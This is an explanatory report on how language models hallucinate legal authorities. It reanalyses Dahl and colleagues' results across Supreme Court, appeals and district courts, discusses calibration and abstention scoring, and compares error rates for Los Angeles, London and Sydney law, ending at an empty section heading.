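# Legal Hallucination and Model Confidence by Court Level, Case Age and Jurisdiction

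## Courts, citations, hallucination and calibration: the terms explained

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text. It writes its answer to a question a fragment of a word at a time. Lawyers use these models for research and drafting, and people without lawyers use them in place of legal advice. Some answers name cases that do not exist or misreport real ones. Researchers call these errors legal hallucinations.

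A common account of the problem has three parts. First, models make more errors on more obscure law, meaning law that comes from a lower court or a smaller jurisdiction, that later courts rarely cite, or that is very old or very new. Second, the models' confidence does not fall to match. Third, findings that a model's confidence is trustworthy therefore do not carry over to law if they rest on general benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers, on many subjects).

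One of these claims can be true while another is false. A model might err more often on obscure trial-court cases, but its reported confidence might also be lower there, matching the higher error rate. Or a model might be overconfident about all law, famous and obscure alike, in which case general benchmarks would mislead for reasons unrelated to obscurity. The sections below therefore test each claim separately. Much of the evidence, especially the large study *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), concerns American federal cases, so the American courts come first.

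### Three levels of federal court

U.S. Courts' *Court Role and Structure* describes three levels of federal courts in the United States, from lowest to highest: 94 district courts, 13 courts of appeals and one Supreme Court. District courts hold trials, where they establish the facts and apply the law to them. Courts of appeals check whether the court below applied the law correctly. Twelve of them cover regions called circuits. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Introduction To The Federal Court System* gives the example of the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The thirteenth, the Federal Circuit, hears appeals on certain subjects, such as patents, from the whole country.

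Courts at different levels produce very different amounts of law. The Supreme Court chooses nearly all of its cases, and it decided 68 after argument in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026). The regional courts of appeals must accept every appeal from a final district-court decision. In fiscal year 2025 they published 3,420 opinions that count as precedent, about one in seven of the opinions and orders in which they decided appeals on the merits. District court filings that year covered a combined 382,692 civil cases and criminal defendants, according to U.S. Courts.

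Only some district-court rulings reach the official printed series, the *Federal Supplement*. The judge in each case decides whether the ruling is important enough to publish, as Johnson, Stidham and colleagues explain in *To Publish or Not Publish*. A researcher who draws trial-court cases from that series therefore tests models on the more visible rulings.

### Precedent and citation

Precedent is the authority that an earlier decision has over a later case on the same question. Lawyers call the practice of following it *stare decisis*, Latin for "to stand by things decided". A court must follow binding precedent, but it may choose to follow persuasive precedent if it finds the reasoning convincing. According to *Which Court Is Binding* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025), a guide for law students, a decision binds a court only if it comes from a higher court whose territory includes that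 court.

A Supreme Court ruling on federal law binds every federal court. A Fourth Circuit ruling binds the district courts in North Carolina but not those in Ohio, which is in the Sixth Circuit. A district court's ruling binds no other court. Once a three-judge panel of an appeals court has published a ruling on a question, later panels of the same circuit must generally follow it until the Supreme Court, Congress or the circuit's judges sitting together (*en banc*) change the rule.

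Because the circuits do not bind one another, the same federal statute can mean different things in different states. The Congressional Research Service lists 97 decisions from 2025 in which an appeals court acknowledged such a split, all still unresolved in July 2026. When the circuits disagree on a question, an answer that doesn't name the circuit is incomplete, even if it accurately reports one court's view.

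A case citation is the address of a decision. Wayne and colleagues use this one as an example:

*Long v. Hooks*, 972 F.3d 442 (4th Cir. 2020) (en banc)

Long and Hooks are the parties. The decision begins on page 442 of volume 972 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series ("F.3d"). The brackets give the court (the Fourth Circuit), the year, and the fact that the full court heard the case, so that the decision binds the circuit's ordinary panels as well as its district courts. A trained reader can tell from the citation where the decision binds and how old it is. The abbreviation for the series also shows the level of the court. As Dahl and colleagues point out, Supreme Court decisions appear in the *U.S. Reports*, appeals-court decisions in the *Federal Reporter* and district-court decisions in the *Federal Supplement*. The citation doesn't show whether a later court has overruled the decision,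 so a lawyer has to check the case's later history.

### Why most people need state and trial-court law

Each state runs its own court system, which is separate from the federal courts rather than a fourth level beneath them. A state system usually has trial courts, an appeals court and a supreme court. U.S. Courts' *Comparing Federal & State Courts* describes state courts as the final arbiters of state law. A case can go from a state's highest court to the US Supreme Court only on a question of federal law. The same court name can refer to different levels in different states, as with the Court of Appeals, which is the middle court in Virginia but the highest in New York.

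State courts handle most ordinary disputes, including most crimes, contracts, injuries, wills and divorces. *State Courts Play a Key Role in American Life* (The Pew Charitable Trusts, 2024) estimates their load at about 66 million cases a year. More than half of these (57%) are traffic matters, mostly tickets, so the total exaggerates how much more work state courts do than federal courts. But landlord-tenant disputes alone make up 4.7%, or about 3.1 million cases, which is about eight times the number of all cases filed in the federal district courts in fiscal 2025. The comparison is rough because the state figure is for 2022, no state reported complete data, six reported nothing usable, and the two systems count cases differently. These problems could not account for such a large difference.

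Many of these people have no lawyer to catch an error. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites earlier research showing that at least one party had no lawyer in about three-quarters of some 20 million state civil cases a year. The figure was 27% for federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019.

Mistakes about trial-court decisions may do less harm than mistakes about appellate decisions, because trial-court decisions don't bind other courts. A person facing eviction needs the state's statute and the rulings of its appeals courts more than the outcome of another tenant's trial. Still, trial-court rulings show how local judges handle a recurring problem, and on narrow questions they may be the only rulings there are. Federal district-court cases are convenient to study, but they are only a stand-in for the state law that most litigants need, which weakens the evidence.

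### Hallucination, fabrication, misstatement and abstention

Dahl and colleagues distinguish three senses of "hallucination". An answer can conflict with the user's prompt (for example, a summary that misstates a document the user supplied), with the model's training text, or with the facts of the world. Here, "hallucination" means only an answer that conflicts with the facts of the law.

- **Hallucination** is any answer that misstates the law, whether or not it names an authority. Example: "A federal district court in Ohio must follow the Fourth Circuit." The answer cites nothing, and it is false.
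- **Fabrication** is the narrower case in which the cited case, statute or quotation does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case of 2023, lawyers filed invented decisions and quotations that ChatGPT had generated, and the court sanctioned them.
- **Misstatement** is a false account of an authority that does exist. Example: "*Long v. Hooks* is a decision of the Ninth Circuit."
- **Abstention** is a reply in which the model gives no answer because it does not know or cannot verify one. Example: "I can't confirm which court decided that case." A flat denial that a real case exists is no abstention. It is a misstatement.

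A program can catch most fabrications by looking up each citation in a database. Misstatements of real cases pass that check, so somebody has to read the case to find them.

Abstentions create a different difficulty, because a researcher has to decide how to score them. An abstention can count as correct (the model said nothing false), as wrong (the user got no answer) or as neither, in which case it drops out of the total. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions about Supreme Court cases and 100 about trial-court cases, with these invented results:

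| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate if abstention is correct | Error rate if abstention is wrong | Error rate if abstention is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Trial courts | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20% | 60% | 33% |

Under the first rule the model is equally reliable on both kinds of case, but under the second it is three times worse on trial courts, even though its answers are the same. The scoring rule can therefore affect whether a study finds that error rises with obscurity, at least for a model that abstains often. Dahl and colleagues counted abstentions as non-hallucinations, and they report that the models they tested abstained too rarely for the choice to matter. That finding applies only to those models, so studies of models that abstain more often need to report abstentions alongside errors.

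### When a real citation is not enough

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) propose a more demanding standard in *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference. They argue that evaluators should treat legal hallucination as a failure of "legal warrant", which depends on whether the authority offered entitles the speaker to make the claim. An authority warrants a claim if it meets five conditions: it exists, supports the proposition, applies in the relevant legal setting, is current on the date in question, and has the rank that the answer gives it. Warrant is thus a relation between a claim *c*, an authority *a* and a context *k*, which includes such matters as jurisdiction, court, date and stage of the case. The same sentence with the same citation may therefore pass in one context and fail in another.

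In their main example, a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A model answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule is real and sets a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil cases. The answer would have been right if the opponent had been a private company, but the next provision, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who believed the answer might give up on day 31 with about a month left to appeal.

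A real case can fail to support the claim it is cited for because of its court, jurisdiction or date. *Long v. Hooks* is a real decision, and a model might describe it perfectly, but a brief that presents it as controlling law in an Ohio district court overstates its authority. It is also an error to present a dissent as the court's ruling or an overruled case as current law. Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight kinds of failure, including non-existent sources, real sources that do not support the claim, neglect of the stage a case has reached, acceptance of a user's false premise, and confident advice where the authority is missing or divided.

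They also take abstention out of the error rate and judge it by context. A good reply may answer, narrow the claim, ask for a missing fact, warn, correct the user or abstain. A model that refuses everything fails because it withholds information that the law would support. This approach avoids the bookkeeping problem above, but someone has to decide which response was right for each question.

The argument about what to measure is strong, but the evidence so far is thin, as the authors acknowledge. Their pilot had six prompts with three answers each, and they wrote all 18 answers by hand, so it tested no deployed model. They also made the default answers cite real and relevant sources, which built in the gap between a citation existing and the citation supporting the claim. The pilot shows that annotators can mark the two separately, but not how often models cite real sources that fail to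 support their claims. Applying the standard at scale would also take a lot of expert time, since a legally trained reviewer has to check the claims in each answer, and a strict reviewer may reject a legitimate inference.

Most of the numbers available so far come from simpler tests, such as whether a model can name the court that decided a case. A model can make few errors on such a test and still give a lot of unwarranted advice.

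### Closed-book answers, calibration and ECE

In a closed-book test, the model answers from what it learned in training, without search or a database. A legal research tool that retrieves documents before writing an answer performs a different task, and its errors may follow a different pattern.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. One that is right only 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but too inaccurate for legal research. A model's confidence can be measured in more than one way, and the choice matters later in this report.

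The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × | accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ |

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n*ᵢ is the number in group *i*, and the sum runs over all the groups. A score of 0 means that confidence and accuracy match in every group. Take ten answers in two groups:

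| Group | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 8 | 0.90 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 |
| Low confidence | 2 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14. Confidence and accuracy are 14 percentage points apart on average.

In this example the model is overconfident in both groups, but the ECE alone would not show that, because the formula uses the size of each gap and ignores its direction. An underconfident model and an overconfident one can therefore get the same score. The ECE is also unstable when there are few answers. If one more of the eight high-confidence answers had been right, accuracy in that group would have been 0.875 and the ECE would have dropped from 0.14 to 0.04. A researcher who wants to measure within-group calibration, such as the ECE for trial-court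 questions alone, therefore needs many questions from that group.

Abstentions also complicate ECE. A reply that gives no answer usually has no confidence figure to compare with the truth, so it is excluded from the calculation. A model that declines the hardest questions may therefore have a better ECE than one that attempts them all, and the two scores cover different sets of questions.

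## Court level: are models worse on lower courts?

The claim that language models do worse on lower courts comes mostly from one experiment. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024), a summary the researchers wrote for the website of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, gave the claim its usual form: models hallucinate more often about case law from lower courts, such as district courts, than about case law from the Supreme Court. The summary appeared in January and covered three models. The full study by Dahl and colleagues followed in April with a fourth model, GPT-4, and error rates for each kind of question.

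Those rates partly support the claim. On most questions, the models did better on Supreme Court cases than on lower-court cases. The further drop from appeals courts to district courts is much less certain, because the evidence for it comes largely from one question that has far more possible answers for district courts than for appeals courts.

### How the study worked

Dahl and colleagues drew 5,000 published cases at random from each of the three federal court levels. To spread the cases over time and place, they sampled by year for the Supreme Court, by circuit and year for the appeals courts, and by state and year for the district courts. The Supreme Court cases run from 1794 to 2015, the appeals cases from 1895 to 2019 and the district cases from 1932 to 2019.

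They then wrote fourteen kinds of question, which they call tasks. Nine have an answer that a program can check against existing databases:

- whether the case exists
- which court decided it
- its citation, given only its name
- who wrote the majority opinion
- whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below
- a word-for-word quotation from the opinion
- a precedent that the opinion cites
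- the year in which a later decision overruled it
- whether two given cases agree with each other

The other five tasks ask for the facts of the case, its procedural posture (how it came to be before that court), its later history, the core legal question and the central holding (the legal rule the case stands for). No database records these in a form a program can check. The researchers used only 100 cases per court level for these tasks. They asked the model each question twice, with its randomness setting turned up so that its answers could vary, and counted a hallucination whenever the two answers contradicted each other. GPT-4 judged whether they did. Two of the researchers also judged 100 pairs by hand, and GPT-4 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

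The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, all from 2023 and tested closed-book. The researchers asked most of the checkable questions both with and without three worked examples, and based their main discussion on the results with examples. They ran more than 800,000 queries in total. Newer models have long since replaced these four, but the experiment is still the most detailed comparison of court levels.

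### The pooled result and what lies beneath it

When Dahl and colleagues pooled the checkable tasks, every model erred least on cases from the Supreme Court, more on those from the appeals courts and most on those from the district courts. They found the better results on the most authoritative court somewhat reassuring, but the weaker results on local courts discouraging.

The pool contains different questions at each level. The researchers did not ask whether a district court had affirmed or reversed, since district courts rarely hear appeals, and they asked about overruling and about agreement between cases only for the Supreme Court. Two of these tasks have only two possible answers, so random guessing would be right about half the time. Including them lowers the models' average error on the higher courts.

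Six tasks cover all three levels. These are GPT-4's hallucination rates on them, with examples in the prompt:

| Task | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the court | 0.0% | 49.1% | 83.1% |
| Author of the opinion | 79.9% | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| A precedent it cites | 82.8% | 95.8% | 92.8% |
| A quotation | 85.4% | 63.7% | 74.3% |
| Citation | 68.9% | 46.8% | 27.0% |
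| Existence | 18.1% | 12.9% | 4.8% |
| Average of the six | 56% | 61% | 62% |

Only the first row shows the steady rise in errors toward lower courts that the pooled result suggests. On authors and cited precedents, GPT-4 did worst on the appeals courts. On citations and existence, the order is reversed, with the fewest errors on district courts.

The average rises from left to right only because the table includes the task of naming the court. The average of the other five tasks is 67% for the Supreme Court, 63% for the appeals courts and 58% for the district courts. By that measure GPT-4 was best on trial courts, but this mostly reflects how the researchers built and scored the tasks rather than knowledge of the cases.

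### Naming the court: 1, 13 or 94 possible answers

The prompt for this task gave the model a case's name, citation and year. The abbreviation in the citation shows the level of the court. "U.S." can only mean the Supreme Court, so a model can score perfectly on those cases without having learned anything about them. "F.3d" leaves 13 courts of appeals to choose from, and "F. Supp." leaves 94 district courts. Dahl and colleagues noted this and expected the task to be harder for lower courts.

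GPT-4 identified the correct court for 100% of Supreme Court cases, 50.9% of appeals court cases and 16.9% of district court cases. A random guess among the courts that fit the citation would be right 100%, 7.7% and 1.1% of the time, respectively. GPT-4 therefore did far better than chance at both lower levels, but its perfect Supreme Court score is no evidence of knowledge because guessing would produce the same result.

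Lucky guesses do not explain the whole difference between 51% and 17%, because the district question also requires a more specific answer. A model that correctly places a case in New York has already found the circuit, but it must still choose among the state's four federal districts. A fairer comparison would count a district-court answer as correct if it named any court in the right circuit, but the published tables do not include that figure.

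The sampling probably widened the gap too. Dahl and colleagues found that models tend to answer with the best-known courts and judges. The sample spreads district cases across the states, so naming a famous district would be wrong more often than in a sample where districts appeared in proportion to their published rulings.

The author task has a milder form of the same problem. The Supreme Court has had nine seats for most of its history, so the year of a case narrows its possible authors to a short list. The appeals courts have many more judges, which may explain some of the gap between GPT-4's 80% error rate on Supreme Court authors and its 96% rate on appellate authors. The number of judges cannot explain why all four models also erred slightly more on appellate authors than on district authors.

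### Existence: real cases only

Every case in the existence task was real, so the correct answer was always "yes". A model that always answers "yes" gets a perfect score, and one that answers "yes" more often for obscure cases than for well-known ones scores higher on the obscure cases, whether or not it knows them better.

Dahl and colleagues checked for this in an appendix by asking about invented cases as well. Each had plausible party names and a citation in the right format for its level, such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*, 656 F.3d 262. These are the error rates on both kinds of case, without examples in the prompt:

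| Model | Real, Supreme Court | Real, appeals | Real, district | Invented, Supreme Court | Invented, appeals | Invented, district |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.4% | 23.7% | 17.4% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 6.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 66.1% | 79.9% | 96.8% |
| PaLM 2 | 5.4% | 2.5% | 1.6% | 17.1% | 67.4% | 70.6% |
| Llama 2 | 30.3% | 15.7% | 24.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-3.5's results show why the original task is misleading. The model recognised 99.9% of the real district-court cases but also accepted 96.8% of the invented ones, so a "yes" from it was almost no evidence that a case was real. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 also accepted invented cases more often at the lower court levels.

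A fairer score averages a model's error rates on real and invented cases, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. From the Supreme Court down to the district courts, GPT-3.5's error rises steadily from 33% to 40% to 48%, as the common claim predicts. PaLM 2's error rises from 11% to 35% and then barely changes, to 36%. GPT-4's stays nearly level (10%, 14% and 12%), and Llama 2 does worst on the Supreme Court (15%, 8% and 12%).

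Dahl and colleagues attributed the results of GPT-4 and Llama 2 to a bias towards denying that any case exists. That bias alone doesn't seem to explain the answers in this table. GPT-4 accepted about 80% of the real Supreme Court cases and none of the invented ones, so it could tell the two groups apart, though perhaps only because the invented names sounded wrong. The explanation fits Llama 2 better when the prompt included examples, since the model then denied the existence of every real case at every court level.

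### Citations: fewer false answers, but hardly any correct ones

GPT-4's results on citations seem to contradict the common claim most directly. It gave a false citation for 69% of Supreme Court cases and for only 27% of district-court cases. The abstentions explain why:

| GPT-4, citation task, with examples | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False citation | 68.9% | 46.8% | 27.0% |
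| Abstained | 17.5% | 52.7% | 72.9% |
| Correct citation | 13.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| False, as a share of citations given | 83.5% | 98.9% | 99.6% |

GPT-4 made fewer errors on district courts because it declined to answer nearly three times out of four, and the study's scoring rule counted those refusals in its favour. It gave a correct citation for only about one district-court case in a thousand. If refusals count as failures or are excluded, the reversed order disappears and GPT-4 does best on Supreme Court cases.

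The court level that looks worst on this task depends on the scoring rule. Abstentions therefore matter here, although the researchers considered them too rare to make a difference. They do not change the direction of the pooled result.

When asked for a case's citation, GPT-4 gives a false one less often for randomly chosen district-court cases than for Supreme Court cases. But when it does give a citation for a district-court case, that citation is likely to be wrong.

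The other models show the same gap in knowledge, and it is easier to see because they rarely or never abstained. GPT-3.5 gave the correct citation for 35.7% of Supreme Court cases, 7.4% of appeals cases and 0.4% of district cases. PaLM 2 was correct for 16.7% of Supreme Court cases and 0.1% at each lower level. Llama 2 got 4.7% of Supreme Court citations right and effectively none of the others.

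Even this result may exaggerate the gap, because the prompt gave only the case name and many decisions share a name. A model asked for the citation of *United States v. Smith* might give the real citation of a different case with that name and receive no credit. Dahl and colleagues reduced the problem by specifying the kind of court, but that narrows the possible cases much less for 94 district courts than for one Supreme Court.

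The quotation task has a different defect, which is that almost no model passed it, so it cannot be used to rank the courts. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4's false quotations and abstentions add up to 100% at each of the three levels, so its hallucination rate varies only because it abstained more often at some levels than at others. GPT-3.5 gave a false quotation every time, whatever the court. Because the models failed this completely even on Supreme Court opinions, the answer format or the matching program may be partly responsible.

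### Facts, history and holdings

For legal research, what a case decided matters more than its citation. The tasks that cover this ground are the ones without known answers, so the rates below show how often two answers to the same question contradicted each other:

| Task | GPT-4: Supreme Court | GPT-4: appeals | GPT-4: district | GPT-3.5: Supreme Court | GPT-3.5: appeals | GPT-3.5: district |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
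| Facts | 46% | 75% | 71% | 70% | 81% | 67% |
| Procedural posture | 47% | 66% | 73% | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| Later history | 8% | 45% | 48% | 22% | 36% | 30% |
| Core legal question | 57% | 81% | 76% | 86% | 88% | 72% |
| Central holding | 60% | 83% | 77% | 73% | 87% | 73% |

GPT-4 contradicted itself much less often about the Supreme Court than about either lower level. For the central holding, the difference between the Supreme Court and the appeals courts is 23 points. With 100 cases per level, the standard errors are mostly between four and five points, so this gap is unlikely to be chance. The six-point difference between appeals and district courts could easily be chance, and it is in the opposite direction from the common claim. GPT-4's very low figure for the later history of Supreme Court cases deserves little weight because, as Dahl and colleagues explain, the model tended to reply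 that the litigation ended with the Supreme Court's decision, which is often false but does not produce a contradiction.

On four of the five tasks, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself no more often about district-court cases than about Supreme Court cases. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 also gave mixed results. When asked about the facts of a case, for example, PaLM 2 contradicted itself for 95% of Supreme Court cases and 88% of cases at each lower court level.

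Contradiction is an imperfect sign of error, however. A model that gives the same wrong answer twice passes the test. Dahl and colleagues therefore call their rates lower bounds on the true hallucination rate. Strictly, the bound is weaker than that, because a contradiction proves only that at least one of the two answers is false. If each answer is false with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of the two is false cannot exceed 2*p*. A contradiction rate of *c* therefore guarantees only that

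*p* ≥ *c* / 2

For GPT-4's account of Supreme Court holdings, *c* is 0.60, so the guaranteed minimum is 30% false answers rather than 60%.

The true error rate was probably well above the contradiction rate. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) checked 300 of the study's answers about central holdings, one for each case, by hand in Westlaw, a commercial legal database. They deliberately favoured answers that had passed the contradiction test, and 115 of the 300 were labelled "non-hallucinated". Only 42 of the 300 were correct, so at least 73 of the 115 answers that had passed were wrong.

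This recheck confirms that the models knew very little about what these cases decided. It also makes the contradiction rates a poor guide to differences between courts. If a model gives a vague, generic account of every obscure trial-court ruling, its two answers will agree and pass the test. GPT-3.5 might then be wrong far more often on district courts than on the Supreme Court, yet look equally reliable on both. The recheck totals combine all models and court levels, so they cannot show whether this happened.

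### A step below the Supreme Court, not a clear slope

The checkable tasks give a better comparison once the most obvious distortions are out of the way. The next table leaves out the task of naming the court and counts an abstention as a failure. It averages the other five tasks that cover all three levels, with examples in the prompt, and shows how often each model failed to give a correct answer:

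| Model | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.6% | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.8% | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| PaLM 2 | 73.5% | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama 2 | 96.5% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

All four models did better on the Supreme Court than on the appeals courts, by 3 to 9 points. Failure rates were nearly the same for the appeals and district courts, except that GPT-4 did slightly better on the district courts. GPT-4 followed the same pattern without examples in the prompt, with failure rates of 73% for the Supreme Court, 83% for the appeals courts and 81% for the district courts. This average still includes the existence task, which favours the lower courts because it uses only real cases. Leaving that task out as well widens GPT-4's gap between the Supreme Court and the appeals courts from about 7 points to about 10.

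The age of the cases does not explain the gap between the Supreme Court and the appeals courts. The Supreme Court sample goes back a century further than the appeals sample, and the models did badly on the Court's oldest cases, so the difference in dates probably made the Supreme Court results worse.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also accepted false premises more often about appeals cases than about Supreme Court cases. Dahl and colleagues asked the models what a named judge had argued in a dissent when that judge had not dissented. GPT-4 accepted the premise in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals cases, and GPT-3.5 in 34% and 41%. At both levels, PaLM 2 nearly always accepted it and Llama 2 almost never did. Dahl and colleagues did not ask this question about district court cases.

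The study gives good evidence that accuracy drops between the Supreme Court and the appeals courts, but it leaves open whether accuracy falls again at the trial level. On citations, quotations and cited precedents, the models failed on appeals-court cases between 93% and 100% of the time. That leaves almost no room for a worse score on district-court cases, so the test could miss a real decline in knowledge. Easier questions would help settle this, provided they had the same number of possible answers at each level.

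For someone who relies on one of these models, the gap in error rates between higher and lower courts matters less than how high the rates are for both. The models did best on Supreme Court cases, but even there their answers were too unreliable to use without checking. GPT-4, for example, named the wrong author for four out of five Supreme Court opinions.

### What later tests add

No known test from 2025 or 2026 repeats this comparison on newer models, and no known test of any date measures how well models recall the decisions of state trial courts. The finding is still repeated as if it described current systems. For example, *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) states in the present tense that models perform poorly on local legal knowledge, and explains that few cases reach the Supreme Court, so training data contains less about the rest.

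Most recent studies vary something other than court level. Liu and colleagues tested successive ChatGPT models up to GPT-5.1, but they asked for whole legal documents and let each model choose which cases to cite, so a model could keep its error rate down by citing only famous cases. *Place Matters* (2025) compares answers about the law of different jurisdictions, not court levels.

Newer benchmarks also tend to include few lower-court cases. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests models on simulated legal consultations, takes its American cases from the federal courts, with the largest share from the Supreme Court. It uses district-court cases for subjects that depend heavily on facts, such as privacy and contracts, so a lower score on those cases might be due to the subject rather than the court. The benchmark's selection of Chinese cases also favours higher courts.

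*Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) reports results by court level, but it gives models the text of European court decisions to classify, so they do not need to remember anything about the cases. Models scored 12.7 percentage points lower when assigning a subject area to Dutch appellate decisions than to first-instance ones. When identifying the type of case in Lithuanian decisions, however, they scored 5.9 points higher on appellate decisions and 2.3 points higher on decisions of the highest court.

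In that benchmark, models did 13.9 points worse at classifying the outcomes of 59 decisions from French courts of appeal than at classifying those of decisions from the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. The outcome categories came from the practice of the Cour de cassation, so they suited its decisions better. As with naming an American court, the gap reflects both the models' ability and how well the task suits the court.

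This research barely covers state courts. *Bridging Legal Knowledge and AI* (2025) asked several systems about New Mexico law, including which citations are common in malpractice cases before the state's Court of Appeals. GPT-4 declined to answer because it had no access to a database, while the newer GPT-4o, used through ChatGPT, named specific cases. A few example questions are not enough to calculate an error rate.

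## Jurisdiction: does accuracy depend on whose law is asked about?

Language models answer questions about some jurisdictions' law more accurately than others'. The usual explanation is that larger or more influential jurisdictions produce more text for models to learn from. There is fairly good evidence that accuracy differs, but much weaker evidence for this explanation, and the American federal courts are an awkward exception to it.

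### The federal circuits

Dahl and colleagues compared the courts of appeals by pooling all four models' results on the checkable questions. They left out cases from before 1982, when the Federal Circuit, the newest of these courts, began work. The models made the fewest errors on cases from the Ninth Circuit (California and nearby states), the Second (New York and its neighbours), the Third (Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware) and the First (most of New England). They tended to do badly on circuits in the middle of the country, and worst on the D.C. Circuit, which covers only Washington. The study shows these results on a shaded map without giving each circuit's rate, so readers can see the order of the circuits but not how large the gaps are.

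Neither a court's influence nor its caseload explains how the appeals courts ranked on accuracy. Lawyers generally consider the D.C. Circuit, which hears many of the challenges to federal agencies' decisions, the most influential appeals court, but it was not near the top. The models did well on both the Ninth Circuit, which handles more cases than any other appeals court, and the First, which has the fewest judges.

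Part of the ranking may come from the models' tendency to name famous courts. A model that always answered "Ninth Circuit" when asked which court decided a case would score 100% on that question for Ninth Circuit cases and 0% for all others, without recognising any of the cases. Naming the court was one of seven checkable questions about appeals cases, so this tendency alone could shift a circuit's pooled error rate by up to 14 points. The worked examples in the prompt may have raised accuracy on Second Circuit cases in the same way, because "Second Circuit" was the answer to one of them. But "D.C. Circuit" was the answer to another, and the models still did worst on D.C. Circuit cases.

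The district-court results have a similar problem. Dahl and colleagues found unusually low error for New York, which fits the idea that models know prominent places best, but also for Hawaii and Idaho. Hawaii and Idaho each have only one federal district, so a model that can place a case in the state can name the court. In New York, a model that always guessed the Southern District, the state's best-known district, would often be right.

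Differences in case age can also look like differences between jurisdictions. When the researchers put the older cases back in, the Eleventh and Federal Circuits moved up in the accuracy ranking. They attributed this to both courts being too new to have very old cases for the models to get wrong. The Eleventh, for example, split from the Fifth in 1981.

The circuits mostly apply the same federal statutes, so their ranking reflects how well models recall cases from each region more than how accurately they state local law.

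### The same problem in three cities

*Place Matters*, by Curran, Sporne and colleagues, tests local law directly. Its main difficulty was finding a fair comparison. A test could ask about one similar statute from each place, but places divide up their law differently, so the questions would cover different amounts of law. California has a single Family Code, for instance, while a family dispute in London may fall under the Children Act 1989, the Child Support Act 1991 or the Matrimonial Causes Act 1973.

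Curran and colleagues borrowed functionalism, a method from comparative law. It starts from a practical problem, such as a landlord who keeps a deposit, and compares how different legal systems solve it. The statutes need not resemble each other to be compared, because they address the same problem.

The researchers took 100 problems from posts on r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum, with 25 each on housing, employment, family law, and crime and traffic. They cut each post down to a short scenario and a question, and removed words that gave away the place, such as "DMV", the American vehicle-licensing office. They put each problem to three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), with versions for Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The model had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarise it. The researchers asked each version ten times and kept the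 most frequent response.

This produced 900 responses. Two lawyers on the team looked up each cited provision and compared its text with the model's summary. A summary that was right in most essential respects counted as a minor error, and anything worse as a major one.

In one Los Angeles case, a model made a minor error when it correctly said that a landlord has 21 days to return a deposit but cited subsection (g)(1) of the statute instead of (h)(1). The error was major in a Sydney case about a defendant who flees before a court date. A model said the provision it cited allowed the court to issue an arrest warrant, but that provision concerns offenders who contest the loss of their parole.

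| | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 138 | 105 | 88 |
| Minor error | 64 | 52 | 45 |
| Major error | 72 | 112 | 138 |
| No law cited | 26 | 31 | 29 |
| Error rate | 45% | 55% | 61% |
| Major error rate | 24% | 37% | 46% |

Major errors account for the whole gap. Minor ones were actually most common for Los Angeles.

Both lawyers labelled 216 of the responses, and on the 201 that cited a law, their agreement had a kappa of 0.66. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, and researchers usually call a score above 0.60 substantial. Some labels are open to dispute, but they could have created the gap between cities only if they were biased against London and Sydney.

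The evidence that the models do better on Los Angeles is stronger than the evidence of a difference between London and Sydney. The six-point gap between London and Sydney could be chance, with 300 responses for each city, and GPT-4o made slightly fewer errors on Sydney (55%) than on London (58%). All three models did best on Los Angeles, although Gemini did only one point better there than on London. GPT-4o had the widest gap, with major errors in 13% of its responses on Los Angeles, 40% on London and 38% on Sydney.

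The prompt allowed a model to reply that no written law applied, and the study counted these replies as non-errors. Gemini gave 75 of the 86 such replies. Excluding all 86 raises the error rates to 50% for Los Angeles, 61% for London and 68% for Sydney, which does not change the order of the cities. However, Gemini falls from second place among the models, with 53% errors, to last, with 71%.

Only 0.5% of the responses named a law that did not exist. Nearly all the errors were therefore misstatements of real statutes, though some responses cited section numbers that those statutes don't contain. The study also provides little evidence about cases, which made up 1.4% of the authorities cited.

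### Why did Los Angeles come out best?

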